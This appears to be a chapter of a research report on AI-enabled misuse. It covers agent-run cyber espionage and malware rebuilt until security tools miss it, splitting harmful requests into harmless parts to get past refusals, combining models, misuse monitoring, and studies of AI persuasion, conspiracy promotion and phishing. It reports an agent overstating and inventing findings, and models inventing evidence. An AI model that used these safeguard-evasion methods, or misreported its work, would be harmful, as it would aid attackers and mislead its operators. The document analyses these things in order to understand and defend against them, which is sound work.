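Anthropic traces the current pattern of attack to a campaign it detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. A Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group divided the work between people and Claude. People chose the targets, and Claude surveyed their systems and looked for weaknesses. A person then decided whether to go ahead. After approval, Claude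 broke in, moved through the network and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take.

In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates from the number, speed and pattern of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators got Claude to cooperate partly by making each request look harmless.

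Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. False reports of success are especially harmful in a long task, because an agent that records a failed step as a success will not retry it and may build later steps on it.

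Security companies normally slow intruders down by learning to recognise their tools, which forces the intruders to build new ones. GTG-20006, the Russian-linked group from Anthropic's 2026 cases, used agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it escaped detection. The human operator mainly stepped in to refine the agents' instructions. The group targeted more than 20 organisations.

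Here the security product itself gave the agents the feedback they needed to correct their work. Anthropic concludes that, "at least in theory", attackers may now get around a new detection faster than defenders can produce the next one. The method would work less well against defenders who look for suspicious behaviour in a network, because attackers may be unable to test against that kind of monitoring beforehand.

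GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group that searched for flaws in security products, divided more of its work among agents. A lead agent split up the work of surveying targets and exploring networks after a break-in, then assigned the pieces to many sub-agents running in parallel. Saved records of targets, stolen passwords and instructions let later sessions continue where earlier ones had stopped. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws that were previously unknown in a month. Thirteen other agents collected public documents on a schedule.

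This arrangement partly avoids compounding errors. If twenty sub-agents each survey a different network and one fails, the other nineteen results are still usable. But the steps within each intrusion still depend on one another, and people stayed more involved in those steps. GTG-10007 targeted roughly fifty organisations around the world, but Anthropic found that its operators did hands-on work only against victims in China.

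Anthropic says that the 2025 operating model has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Its hand-picked cases show that many kinds of attacker can work this way, but not how many attackers do.

### The model's share and the scaffold's

All three groups relied on software around the model as well as the model itself. GTG-1002's framework tracked each attack, connected Claude to the tools and passed results from one stage to the next. The tools were mostly ordinary open-source programs for security testing, and the group's own development work went into connecting them.

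In an AISI experiment, a better scaffold raised one model's cyber score by nearly 10 percentage points and needed only about 13% as many tokens as a basic scaffold to reach a 25% success rate. Scaffolds have made an even larger difference in software engineering, where the best one in late 2024 raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the leading model with a minimal scaffold. The gap later narrowed, although AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the test had become too easy.

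Changing the model can matter more than improving the scaffold. The security company Irregular tests models on complete attack scenarios, in which they have to plan, adapt and recover from failures. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra, the next model. That 32-point gain is over three times what AISI gained from two weeks of work on a scaffold, though the tests were different, so the comparison is rough. The early results on The Last Ones also did not depend on an elaborate scaffold. The original evaluation used a standard agent design with common security tools, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

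The scaffold is also easier to obtain than a capable model, because attackers can download a public framework or use Claude to build one, as GTG-10007 did. A company that restricts its own coding product would therefore remove a convenient scaffold, but attackers could still use others. An attacker without a capable model has a harder problem, because a framework can store notes and retry failed steps but cannot find a new approach when every known one has failed.

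### Whether general ability is enough

The strongest version of the claim is that a model's ability to carry out long attacks depends only on its general capability. If so, two models with equal scores on unrelated tests should do equally well on a cyber range, provided they have the same scaffold and budget and neither refuses.

The available comparisons nearly meet the conditions of this test. A joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, published by NIST (2026), found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5. This gap would count against the claim if Kimi K3 matched those models in general ability, but the evaluation covered only cyber skills, so Kimi K3 may have been less capable overall.

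There is better evidence that long tasks require more than skill at their parts. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that did well at separate tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but failed when they had to put the tasks in order or fix errors they had caused. AISI found that one open-weight model trailed the leading models by four to seven months and was further behind on long cyber ranges than on narrow cyber tasks. The borderline second component in Epoch AI's analysis may reflect a similar separation across ordinary benchmarks.

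Keeping track of a plan and recovering from mistakes are as useful for booking flights as for espionage, so the ability to carry out long tasks can have general uses even if it doesn't exactly match a model's average score. Progress is also less uniform than the trends suggest. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

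A long attack also requires knowledge of security, and the same model performs very differently with a different scaffold or budget. One recent model's 80% horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours when AISI gave it twenty times as many tokens. Extra computing helped most on tasks where an agent could check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack, and helped little when feedback was weak. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. General ability probably explains most of the growth in long attacks since 2023, but hacking benefits from it unusually quickly because an agent can often tell at once whether a step has worked.

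## Splitting a harmful task into parts that look harmless

An agent that divides up its own work can see the whole goal and refuse. When a person or a weaker model divides the work, the more capable model receives only the pieces. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites a threat report on people who applied for remote jobs under false identities. These applicants asked language models for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do. No single request revealed that the applicant's identity was false.

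People can split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions without meaning to disguise it. Brown and colleagues also describe the man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT, among other things, how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. He may have just asked about whatever he didn't know.

Refusals cannot prevent such misuse if many harmful tasks consist of parts with legitimate uses and a model can judge only what it receives. A model could then refuse every openly harmful request and still do most of a harmful task. This reasoning is behind Narayanan and Kapoor's claim in AI Snake Oil that safety is not a property of a model. In the simplest case, the deadline email, the model writes one harmless part and the criminal supplies the rest. They also imagine a model that never writes anything false.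 A propagandist could have it summarise real news stories accurately and then add the misleading context himself. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones.

The premises support only the claim that refusals are not enough on their own, which is narrower than the slogan. Refusals may still help a good deal, and safeguards outside the model may prevent some of the misuse that refusals don't.

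### Which tasks come apart

Any harmful text can trivially be split into harmless parts, because every text consists of letters and no company would forbid a model to output letters. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) raise this case in *LLM Censorship* and point out that anyone who could assemble a forbidden text from letters would already have to know the text. Splitting helps only if the parts contain something the user lacks and the user knows how to fit them together. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, meets the first condition because ordinary software also encrypts files. The second condition depends on the user's knowledge, although a model may also supply some of the plan.

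A harmful task is easiest to split when the difficult work is legitimate and the harmful part is easy, as with propaganda. Biological weapons are a less clear case. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of a would-be attacker's questions would concern synthetic biology in general, so a model could reliably avoid helping only by refusing all bioengineering questions. But some of the questions may be specific enough to reveal the attacker's purpose.

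Brown and colleagues tested this with 50 multiple-choice biology questions. They chose questions that weak models usually got wrong, that Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused, and that several strong models answered the same way. They compared asking a system each question directly with having a small open-weight model split the question into parts, collect the system's answers to those parts, and choose an option.

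| System | Correct when asked directly | Correct when asked in parts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 66% |
| o3 | 31% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 81% |

Splitting the questions into parts raised scores most for the systems that refused most. Scores ranged from 1% to 78% when the systems were asked directly and from 46% to 82% when they were asked in parts, so splitting removed much of the difference that refusals had made. The two Claude models' low direct scores partly reflect how Brown and colleagues chose the questions, but GPT-5 shows the same pattern and was not used to choose them. Because the test is multiple-choice, some of the correct answers must be lucky guesses.

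In difficult biology, though, the models still treated more than half of the parts as dangerous. GPT-5 answered only 48% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42%, but those answers were enough to raise the score substantially.

When a model was willing to answer a question directly, splitting the question gave worse results, presumably because some of the meaning is lost in the process. In terms of the earlier formula, splitting raises the compliance rate and lowers ability. It therefore helps against a system that refuses a lot but does almost nothing for a user of o3-mini. Using a small model that was better at dividing questions raised the score against o3 from 52% to 69%, although the small model still could not answer the questions itself.

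### What a model can tell from one part

A filter, like the model, can miss a harmful task that has been split into harmless-looking parts. Glukhov and colleagues define censorship as a rule that checks each text against a permitted set and replaces any text outside it. A user who collects permitted texts in separate conversations and combines them elsewhere can get a forbidden result even though the rule worked correctly each time. They note that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his fictional Three Laws of Robotics, in which several robots together poison a person through actions that each seem innocent.

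Glukhov and colleagues also prove limits on filtering a single output. One uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is of a forbidden kind. Another applies when users may be able to decode outputs in ways the filter does not know. Any permitted text could then be a forbidden text in encoded form, so a filter that must block a forbidden meaning in all its forms has to block everything or nothing.

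These are worst-case results. Real computers have finite memory, so Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to them, and a filter that misses some disguised outputs can still stop many people. Combining permitted texts is a more serious problem in practice, because it works even when the filter makes no mistakes.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much a user learns from answers that are each acceptable. Let p₀ be the probability that the user's own weaker model gives to the correct answer to a forbidden question beforehand, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is then:

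leakage = p₁ × ln(p₁/p₀)

If the user's probability of being right rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is about 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but gives only 0.02, because the user is still almost certain to be wrong. On biology questions, splitting the task with one small model leaked 0.95 on average, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreak method, and triggered the safety filter less often. On chemistry questions, the advantage of splitting with the same model was not statistically significant.

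They then prove that limiting this leakage must make the model less useful to legitimate users. The simplest way to limit it is to withhold answers at random. Suppose the most revealing answer would leak 0.5 and the company allows 0.05. The model may then answer such questions only one time in ten, whoever is asking. To keep the total at 0.05 over ten independent questions, the company can allow only 0.005 for each, so the model may answer only one time in a hundred.

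A cleverer method could do better, but only for people whose questions differ from the forbidden one. A general result in the same work shows that an honest user can learn at most the permitted leakage plus an amount that depends on how far the knowledge she wants differs from the forbidden knowledge. A vaccine researcher might therefore lose access to a lot of useful information, while a pastry chef would be unaffected. This result expresses the inseparable sense of "inherent" mathematically, and it holds for any model, however well trained.

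A model can judge only the information it receives, but companies decide what that includes. Some chatbots now draw on a user's earlier conversations, and an agent may read a whole folder of files before it acts. With that much context, a model can sometimes recognise a purpose that would not be clear from a single question.

### Two models on one task

A user with access to two models can split a task between them even when one of its parts is openly harmful. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave the first systematic evidence of this. In their formal setting, an adversary chooses a model from a set at each turn and writes it a prompt based on the record so far. He wins if an output passes a fixed test, such as being working malicious code, within a set number of turns. The adversary must not be able to write the winning output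 himself, since he could then have any model copy it. The setting therefore suits misuse that has to run automatically or that is beyond the person's own skill.

The goal in the main experiment was to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The experiment used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, giving 300 trials for every pair of models. The stronger model handled the difficult, legitimate part and the weaker one handled the harmful part. The table gives the results with Claude 3 Opus, which was Anthropic's most capable model at the time and never succeeded alone.

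| Weaker model | Best result alone | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

Each model's score alone is its best result without a second model, including a version in which it did both parts itself, so splitting the task was not enough without the second model. The largest gain came from pairing Llama 2 70B with Claude 3 Opus, which raised its success rate from about 3% of trials to 43%. Other pairs gained much less. Llama 2 13B seems to have been too weak to use the other model's output, and Mixtral could already do a quarter of the tasks alone. Mixtral did no better with the smaller Claude 3 Haiku than by itself.

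GPT-4 graded the programs, because having experts check about 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. Jones and colleagues argue that grading errors are unlikely to explain gains this large. However, the combined programs started from polished code by a stronger model, and an automated grader might be more likely to judge that such code works. A separate experiment with image models gives some reassurance, because the researchers graded the images by hand without knowing which model had made them. The task was to produce nude images in unrealistic settings, and the pair of models succeeded 30% of the time, while neither model alone did better than 2%.

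These results come from models of early 2024, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current ones. A current open-weight model may be able to write the flawed program without help, in which case the guarded model adds nothing to that task. The guarded model would instead help with harder tasks, which is why Brown and colleagues chose questions that weak models could not answer. The benefit can also outlast the conversation. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning an open model on harmless answers from a guarded model could close about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted leading one in a dangerous field, though safeguards still reduced the uplift.

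### Whether better models make splitting more dangerous

Jones and colleagues found that success generally rose with the ability of both models. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, offer a theoretical reason and a larger comparison. They consider a user who asks several acceptable questions in separate conversations and combines the answers outside the model. Their main theorem is:

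|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

- R is the probability that the combined result is forbidden when the real model answers the questions.
- R* is the same probability if the answers came from an ideal model, one that had learned the patterns of answers in the training data perfectly.
- k is the number of questions.
- Δ is the excess loss, meaning how much worse the real model is at predicting the ideal model's answers than the ideal model itself, averaged over the permitted questions and measured in natural logarithms.

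The proof has three steps. The differences between the real and ideal models add up to kΔ over k independent answers. Combining the answers cannot increase this total. Finally, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that the probability of any outcome differs by at most √(kΔ/2) between the two models.

With five questions, R* = 0.5 and Δ = 0.02, the gap is at most √0.05, or about 0.22, so the real risk is at least 0.28. If a better model brings Δ down to 0.002, the gap is at most about 0.07 and the real risk is at least 0.43. The minimum risk rises as the model improves, even though nobody has trained it to do anything harmful.

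But the theorem does not show that the risk rises as the model improves. It also caps the risk, at 0.72 in the first case and 0.57 in the second, so a model whose risk started at 0.65 would have to become safer. Improving the model brings R closer to R*, which depends on whether the training data contains the ingredients of the harmful result. With R* = 0.1 and Δ = 0.02, the lower limit is below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

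The values of Δ in the example are also very small. Δ is the excess loss on a whole answer, added up over its tokens, so a model with an excess loss of 0.01 per token would have a Δ of 1 on an answer of 100 tokens. The bound on the gap would then be about 1.6, which is useless because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Refusal training loosens the bound further, since it deliberately moves a model away from the answers in its training data. The theorem is best read as a description of a mechanism, and it cannot be used to estimate the risk from any actual product.

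Liao and colleagues trained small models from scratch to look for the mechanism. They left 100 complete sets of everyday instructions out of the training text but included the separate facts behind them. The larger of these models gave the missing instructions a higher probability than the smaller ones did. This is fair evidence that models can combine scattered facts, though the instructions were harmless and the models were tiny.

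The comparison of real models used 600 harmful goals, 50 in each of 12 fields from phishing to public safety. The same open-weight model, which did not refuse requests, split every goal into five neutral questions and combined the answers, so only the model answering the questions varied. Four language models then judged which of two combined results would give more practical help, and a result won if at least three of them chose it. Within both the Qwen3 family (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) and the Gemma3 family (1 to 27 billion), larger models tended to give more help than smaller ones. Comparing models within a family does not perfectly isolate the effect of ability, but it removes many differences in training and safeguards.

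The four judges often disagreed. When they compared Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.2, at least three agreed in 81% of cases, but all four agreed in only 21%, and agreement beyond chance was close to zero. No experts checked the results. The experiment also didn't compare splitting the task with asking for the harmful result directly, so it cannot show how much splitting added.

Outright refusals lowered the measured risk. DeepSeek-Chat refused 11% of the neutral questions completely, the highest rate of the eight models, and the judges found its results less helpful than those of the medium and large Qwen3 and Gemma3 models. Each goal depended on five questions, so if refusals were independent, an 11% rate would leave about 44% of goals without at least one answer. GPT-5.2 refused only 2% completely. In another 19% of cases it declined but still included something useful, and its combined results remained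 among the most helpful.

DeepSeek-Chat differs from the other models in more than its refusals, so this is weak evidence about cause. It does support Cullen O'Keefe's view that some safety measures belong in the model. Refusing one part can spoil a task if that part matters and the user cannot get it elsewhere. Yet across all eight models, about 90% of the neutral questions drew no refusal of any kind. The contrast with GPT-5's 48% on difficult biology suggests that how well splitting works depends heavily on the field.

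### Watching the account instead of the question

The best reply to the argument from splitting is Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposal to review whole accounts afterwards. They add that an investigator may have evidence from outside the conversations, such as text from the account that has already appeared in a propaganda campaign on social media. Under this proposal, the system is responsible for detecting the misuse because a model cannot do it alone.

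Brown and colleagues tested how much it helps to judge a user's questions together. They scored detectors by the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ordinary safety filter scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts of split questions. Training on examples of these attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76. They then collected each user's most suspicious questions and had a model judge them as a set, which raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86 for a larger model.

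That is a clear improvement, though it shrank when most of a user's questions were innocent. This kind of monitoring would also be hard to use for automatic blocking. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that a company can accept stopping or escalating only a small fraction of harmless traffic, so a monitor should be judged by how much misuse it catches at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose that 100 of a service's million users are malicious, and a monitor flags 80% of them and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 80 malicious users and about 10,000 innocent ones. Human reviewers could use that list to decide whom to investigate, but it would be unreasonable to ban everyone on it.

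A monitor must also find the questions that belong together. Someone planning to sell fake concert tickets might ask about printing one day and resale websites the next, in questions that share almost no words. Liao and colleagues trained a small model to match questions by their likely purpose instead of their wording. When safety filters received a new question with one match, they recognised between 39% and 54% of the harmful cases, depending on the filter. With five matches, they recognised between 59% and 77%. Matching became much less reliable when the records contained similar questions that other people had asked for different reasons, especially for questions with harmful purposes.

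Such a monitor has to store and search people's conversations, which raises questions about consent and how long a company should keep them. It also depends on knowing which conversations belong to the same person. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if a service cannot link a person's accounts and has no further evidence or control, monitoring requests cannot reliably stop splitting without also blocking many legitimate users.

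## Persuasion and deception in conversation

Most of the messages in a romance scam look harmless, even when read together. The scammer asks about the victim's day, offers sympathy and makes plans. The harm comes at the end, when the victim sends money to a person who does not exist. To help with such a scam, a model must be able to win people over and be willing to deceive them, and its messages must lead to a payment. Most studies measure only one of these. A model that shifts political opinions in an experiment might refuse to argue for a lie, and willingness to lie might not be enough to get a victim to pay.

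### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how well language models could change the minds of 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model and rated it again. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 positions. The researchers told the models to persuade participants using one of eight randomly chosen strategies, and compared the participants' final opinions with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

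Larger models persuaded only slightly better than small ones, which suggests that persuasion does not come mainly from a model's size and the amount of its training. Each tenfold increase in the computing used for pre-training added 1.59 percentage points (interval 1.07 to 2.13). In the version of the study accepted by *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues put the average effect of the leading models at 10.6 points, so a hundredfold increase in computing would raise it only to about 13.8.

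Post-training made a bigger difference than scale. OpenAI released one version of GPT-4o in August 2024 and another in March 2025, and outside estimates put both at the same scale. The older version moved opinions by 8.6 points and the newer one by 11.8, and in a direct comparison the gap was 3.5 points. Each tenfold increase in computing adds 1.59 points, so a company would need about 160 times as much computing to gain 3.5 points from scale alone. Grok-3, with an estimated 12 times the computing of GPT-4o, moved opinions by only 9.1 points. The true scale of these models is not public, but the conclusion holds unless the estimates are badly wrong.

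The researchers also made a small model more persuasive. They trained a separate reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, an open-weight Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. Training Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added a statistically insignificant 0.26 points.

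In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg presents the result as evidence that people can fine-tune very small models to match huge proprietary ones. This slightly overstates the result, because the gain came from a reward model that chose among the small model's replies, and that reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. Anyone copying the method would need a capable model to judge replies and many conversations with real people. A small open-weight model might work as the judge, but the experiment did not include one. The result is therefore good evidence that a system can be much more persuasive than the model inside it, but weaker evidence that anyone with a laptop can build such a system.

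Giving the model personal details about the participant, such as age, party or reasons for an opinion, added only 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. The most effective strategy, supplying a lot of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to persuade. Differences in the number of checkable claims explained about 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among models that companies had post-trained themselves.

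These results count against raw scale as the main cause, but they leave a role for general ability. A model needs broad knowledge and fluent writing to produce twenty relevant claims in nine minutes, and the same skills are useful for tutoring and research. Scale does help, but differences in post-training can hide its effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes identical post-training, each tenfold increase in computing added 1.83 points (interval 1.42 to 2.25). Among models with their companies' own post-training, the increase was 0.32 points, which was not clearly different from zero.

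General capability may matter for persuasion mostly up to the point where a model can write coherently and stay on topic. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* examined written messages rather than conversations. Larger models were more persuasive, but their advantage shrank towards zero once the analysis controlled for whether messages were coherent and on topic. Leading models already had top scores on both, so further gains in capability may not make their short messages much more persuasive. Conversations leave more room for improvement. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a discussion with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more.

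*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. The topics were the American minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the second experiment, the models always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people who took its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Grok 4 came last even though its developer, xAI, had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a difficult test of expert knowledge.

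The ranking also depended on the instructions. When the researchers simply told the models to persuade, GPT-5's effect was 20.4 points and Claude's was 17.4. When they told the models to rely on information, the instruction that had worked best in the British experiments, Claude's effect rose to 20.3 points and GPT-5's fell to 11.0.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. In their first experiment, the models shifted support on immigration by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a human campaign video. But the video lasted a minute at most and could not answer objections, so some of the models' advantage probably comes from the conversational format. The evidence that persuasiveness improved from one generation to the next is weak. On the minimum wage, Claude's effect rose from 15.9 points to 16.7 between versions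 while Gemini's fell from 14.1 to 13.6, and the two experiments differed in design. It seems safer to say that all the leading models of 2025 could change people's minds, and that how well each one did so depended on its post-training and instructions.

### Willingness to argue for a falsehood

Models almost never refused in these political experiments. In the second American experiment, Chen and colleagues found only one conversation in which a model declined to take sides. Their compliance was reasonable, because people campaign honestly on both sides of the minimum wage, and a model that refused to help would be useless to all of them. False conspiracy theories are a better test of what models are willing to argue.

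In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of these theories false. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, then talked with a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory.

The first three experiments used GPT-4o. One used a version that a safety organisation had retrained to remove nearly all its safeguards, another used the standard version, and a third used the standard version with instructions to make only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth experiment used four newer models with their usual safeguards. The instructions allowed the models to invent evidence in every experiment except the truthfulness one. The table shows the results for models instructed to argue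 for the theory.

| Model | Argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

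The first two rows compare standard GPT-4o with a version retrained to remove its safeguards. The retrained version raised belief by only 1.7 points more, a difference that was not statistically significant. The standard model argued for the theory just as often as the retrained one, so its safeguards had not been restraining this use, and removing them could not change much. The result therefore doesn't show that safeguards are useless against persuasion.

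The truthfulness experiment instead added a safeguard, an instruction that cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6 when the model argued for the theory. When the model argued against it, belief fell by 11.0 points, compared with 12.9 for the standard version, a difference that could be chance. Unlike a general limit on persuasiveness, the instruction weakened the harmful use much more than the beneficial one, so the harm in this case is at least partly separable from the benefit.

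Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to conversations in which the model did not comply, but their figures suggest a more even split. The truthful model failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of conversations, often because it started listing accurate facts and ended up on the other side. In those conversations, belief fell by 14.4 points. For the overall average to come out near 4.6, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points in the rest:

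(0.852 × 7.8) + (0.148 × −14.4) ≈ 4.5

On this calculation, weaker arguments account for the fall from 11.9 to 7.8, and non-compliance for the fall from 7.8 to 4.6. Weaker arguments explain slightly more than half of the safeguard's effect. The split is approximate, because the model may have complied on the theories that were easiest to defend.

### Misleading with true statements

Even a truthful model raised belief in theories that were mostly false. Costello and colleagues call misleading someone with true statements "paltering." For example, a model could accurately report that a town's water contains a chemical that is poisonous in large doses, without mentioning that the amount in the water is harmless. In these conversations the model chose the misleading context, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's imagined propagandist had to add it himself.

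False statements seem to contribute less to persuasion than one might expect. In each experiment, Costello and colleagues looked separately at the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Those conversations raised belief by 10.7 points for the version of GPT-4o without safeguards and by 11.5 for the standard version, not far below the overall averages. The percentage of claims that were false was about half as high for Claude Opus 4.6 as for Grok 4 or Gemini 3 Pro, but Claude had the largest effect of all. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

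More persuasive models tend to be less accurate, however. The newer GPT-4o was much better at changing political opinions than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues think the inaccuracy is more likely to be a by-product of persuasion than its cause. A model told to produce as many relevant facts as possible may run out of accurate ones.

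If falsehoods add so little, it is unclear why the instruction to be truthful worked so well. It may have done more than remove false claims, for instance by prompting the model to add context or admit that the evidence was weak. This matters for the design of safeguards because a filter that checks each claim separately would pass the story about the town's water, while a model that judges whether the whole argument leads to a false conclusion might not write it.

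### Equally able models, different answers

GPT-5.2 behaved as if it already had such a safeguard. When instructed to promote the theory, it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average, so GPT-5.2 could evidently change minds, though it did so in the opposite direction from its instructions.

This makes the fourth experiment a good comparison of models with similar ability. All four models were among the most advanced available, all received the same instructions, and each participant talked to a randomly assigned model. Three of the models went along with the deception in 88 to 97% of conversations, while GPT-5.2 did so in 21%. This difference is hard to explain by general ability and much easier to explain by choices that OpenAI made and the other companies did not. The comparison would be stronger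 with the models' scores on unrelated tests and with results from a version of GPT-5.2 without its safeguards, which would show how well it can argue for a conspiracy theory when it complies.

The result exposes another fault in the formula that multiplies ability by compliance. Under this formula, a refusal leaves the user with nothing, so success can never fall below zero. But here, someone trying to spread a conspiracy theory through GPT-5.2 would have ended up with an audience that believed it less.

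The newer models that complied raised belief by 16 to 23 points, compared with 12 for the standard GPT-4o. This difference is consistent with general ability contributing to persuasion. But the newer models also wrote about twice as many words per conversation and were tested on a younger sample, so it is unclear how much general ability contributed.

The two forms of truthfulness differ in how well they would hold up against a determined user. An instruction to be truthful works only if whoever writes the instructions includes it. A company can include one in its own chat application, but a propagandist who uses a programming interface or an open-weight model can leave it out. Costello and colleagues describe their instruction as a proof of concept. GPT-5.2's behaviour came from its default safeguards and persisted even when instructions expressly allowed it to invent evidence. This suggests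 it would hold up better, though the experiment included no jailbreaks.

### From changing a mind to taking money

A fraudster needs people to act, but persuasion in an experiment does not always lead to action. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants, before and after the conversation, to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to publish it. Conversations against the theory cut the share of people willing to publish a post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Conversations in its favour with Claude and Grok raised belief by more than 20 points, but they raised the share willing to publish such a post by less than 9 points, and neither model's increase in that share was quite statistically significant.

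People may hesitate to publish a doubtful claim because their friends will see it. A payment to a supposed lover or investment adviser is private, so embarrassment might not deter the victim as much. But a payment also costs far more than a post. The experiment is a reason not to assume that people will act on what they believe, though it cannot show how large the gap between belief and action would be in a fraud.

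Corrections worked well in the laboratory. After the conversation with the version of GPT-4o without safeguards, participants learned that the model might have misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief dropped by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. A fraud victim may get no such correction until the money is gone. The fake law firms in OpenAI's February 2026 report used ChatGPT to produce bogus confidentiality agreements, meant to discourage victims from asking anyone else for help. Without a correction, some of the effect can last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

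An average is also a poor guide to how a model affects the people a fraudster targets. The version of GPT-4o without safeguards moved belief in a conspiracy theory by 40 points or more in only 7% of participants, but a scam can make money from a much smaller proportion. Scammers also choose their targets. Former scam workers interviewed for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) described screening strangers for money, loneliness and lack of suspicion, and dropping the rest early. A survey average could therefore understate how well a model does with the people scammers pursue.

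Other features of the experiments probably exaggerate the effect. Costello and colleagues selected people who were undecided. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and doubt that people would willingly have long political discussions with a model outside a survey. Someone who receives an unexpected message from a stranger can ignore it. The experiments show that models can persuade some people within minutes, but they don't estimate how many people a model could defraud.

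### Phishing in the field

Phishing is easier to test outside the laboratory, because researchers can count how many people click on a link. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) reports a trial among the 7,741 employees of a German university, run as part of its security training. Some employees received a generic email, and others received one that drew on public information about them. Models wrote some emails of each kind, and people wrote the rest.

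| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised, written by a person | 99 | 24.2% |
| Personalised, written by models | 3,177 | 10.0% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
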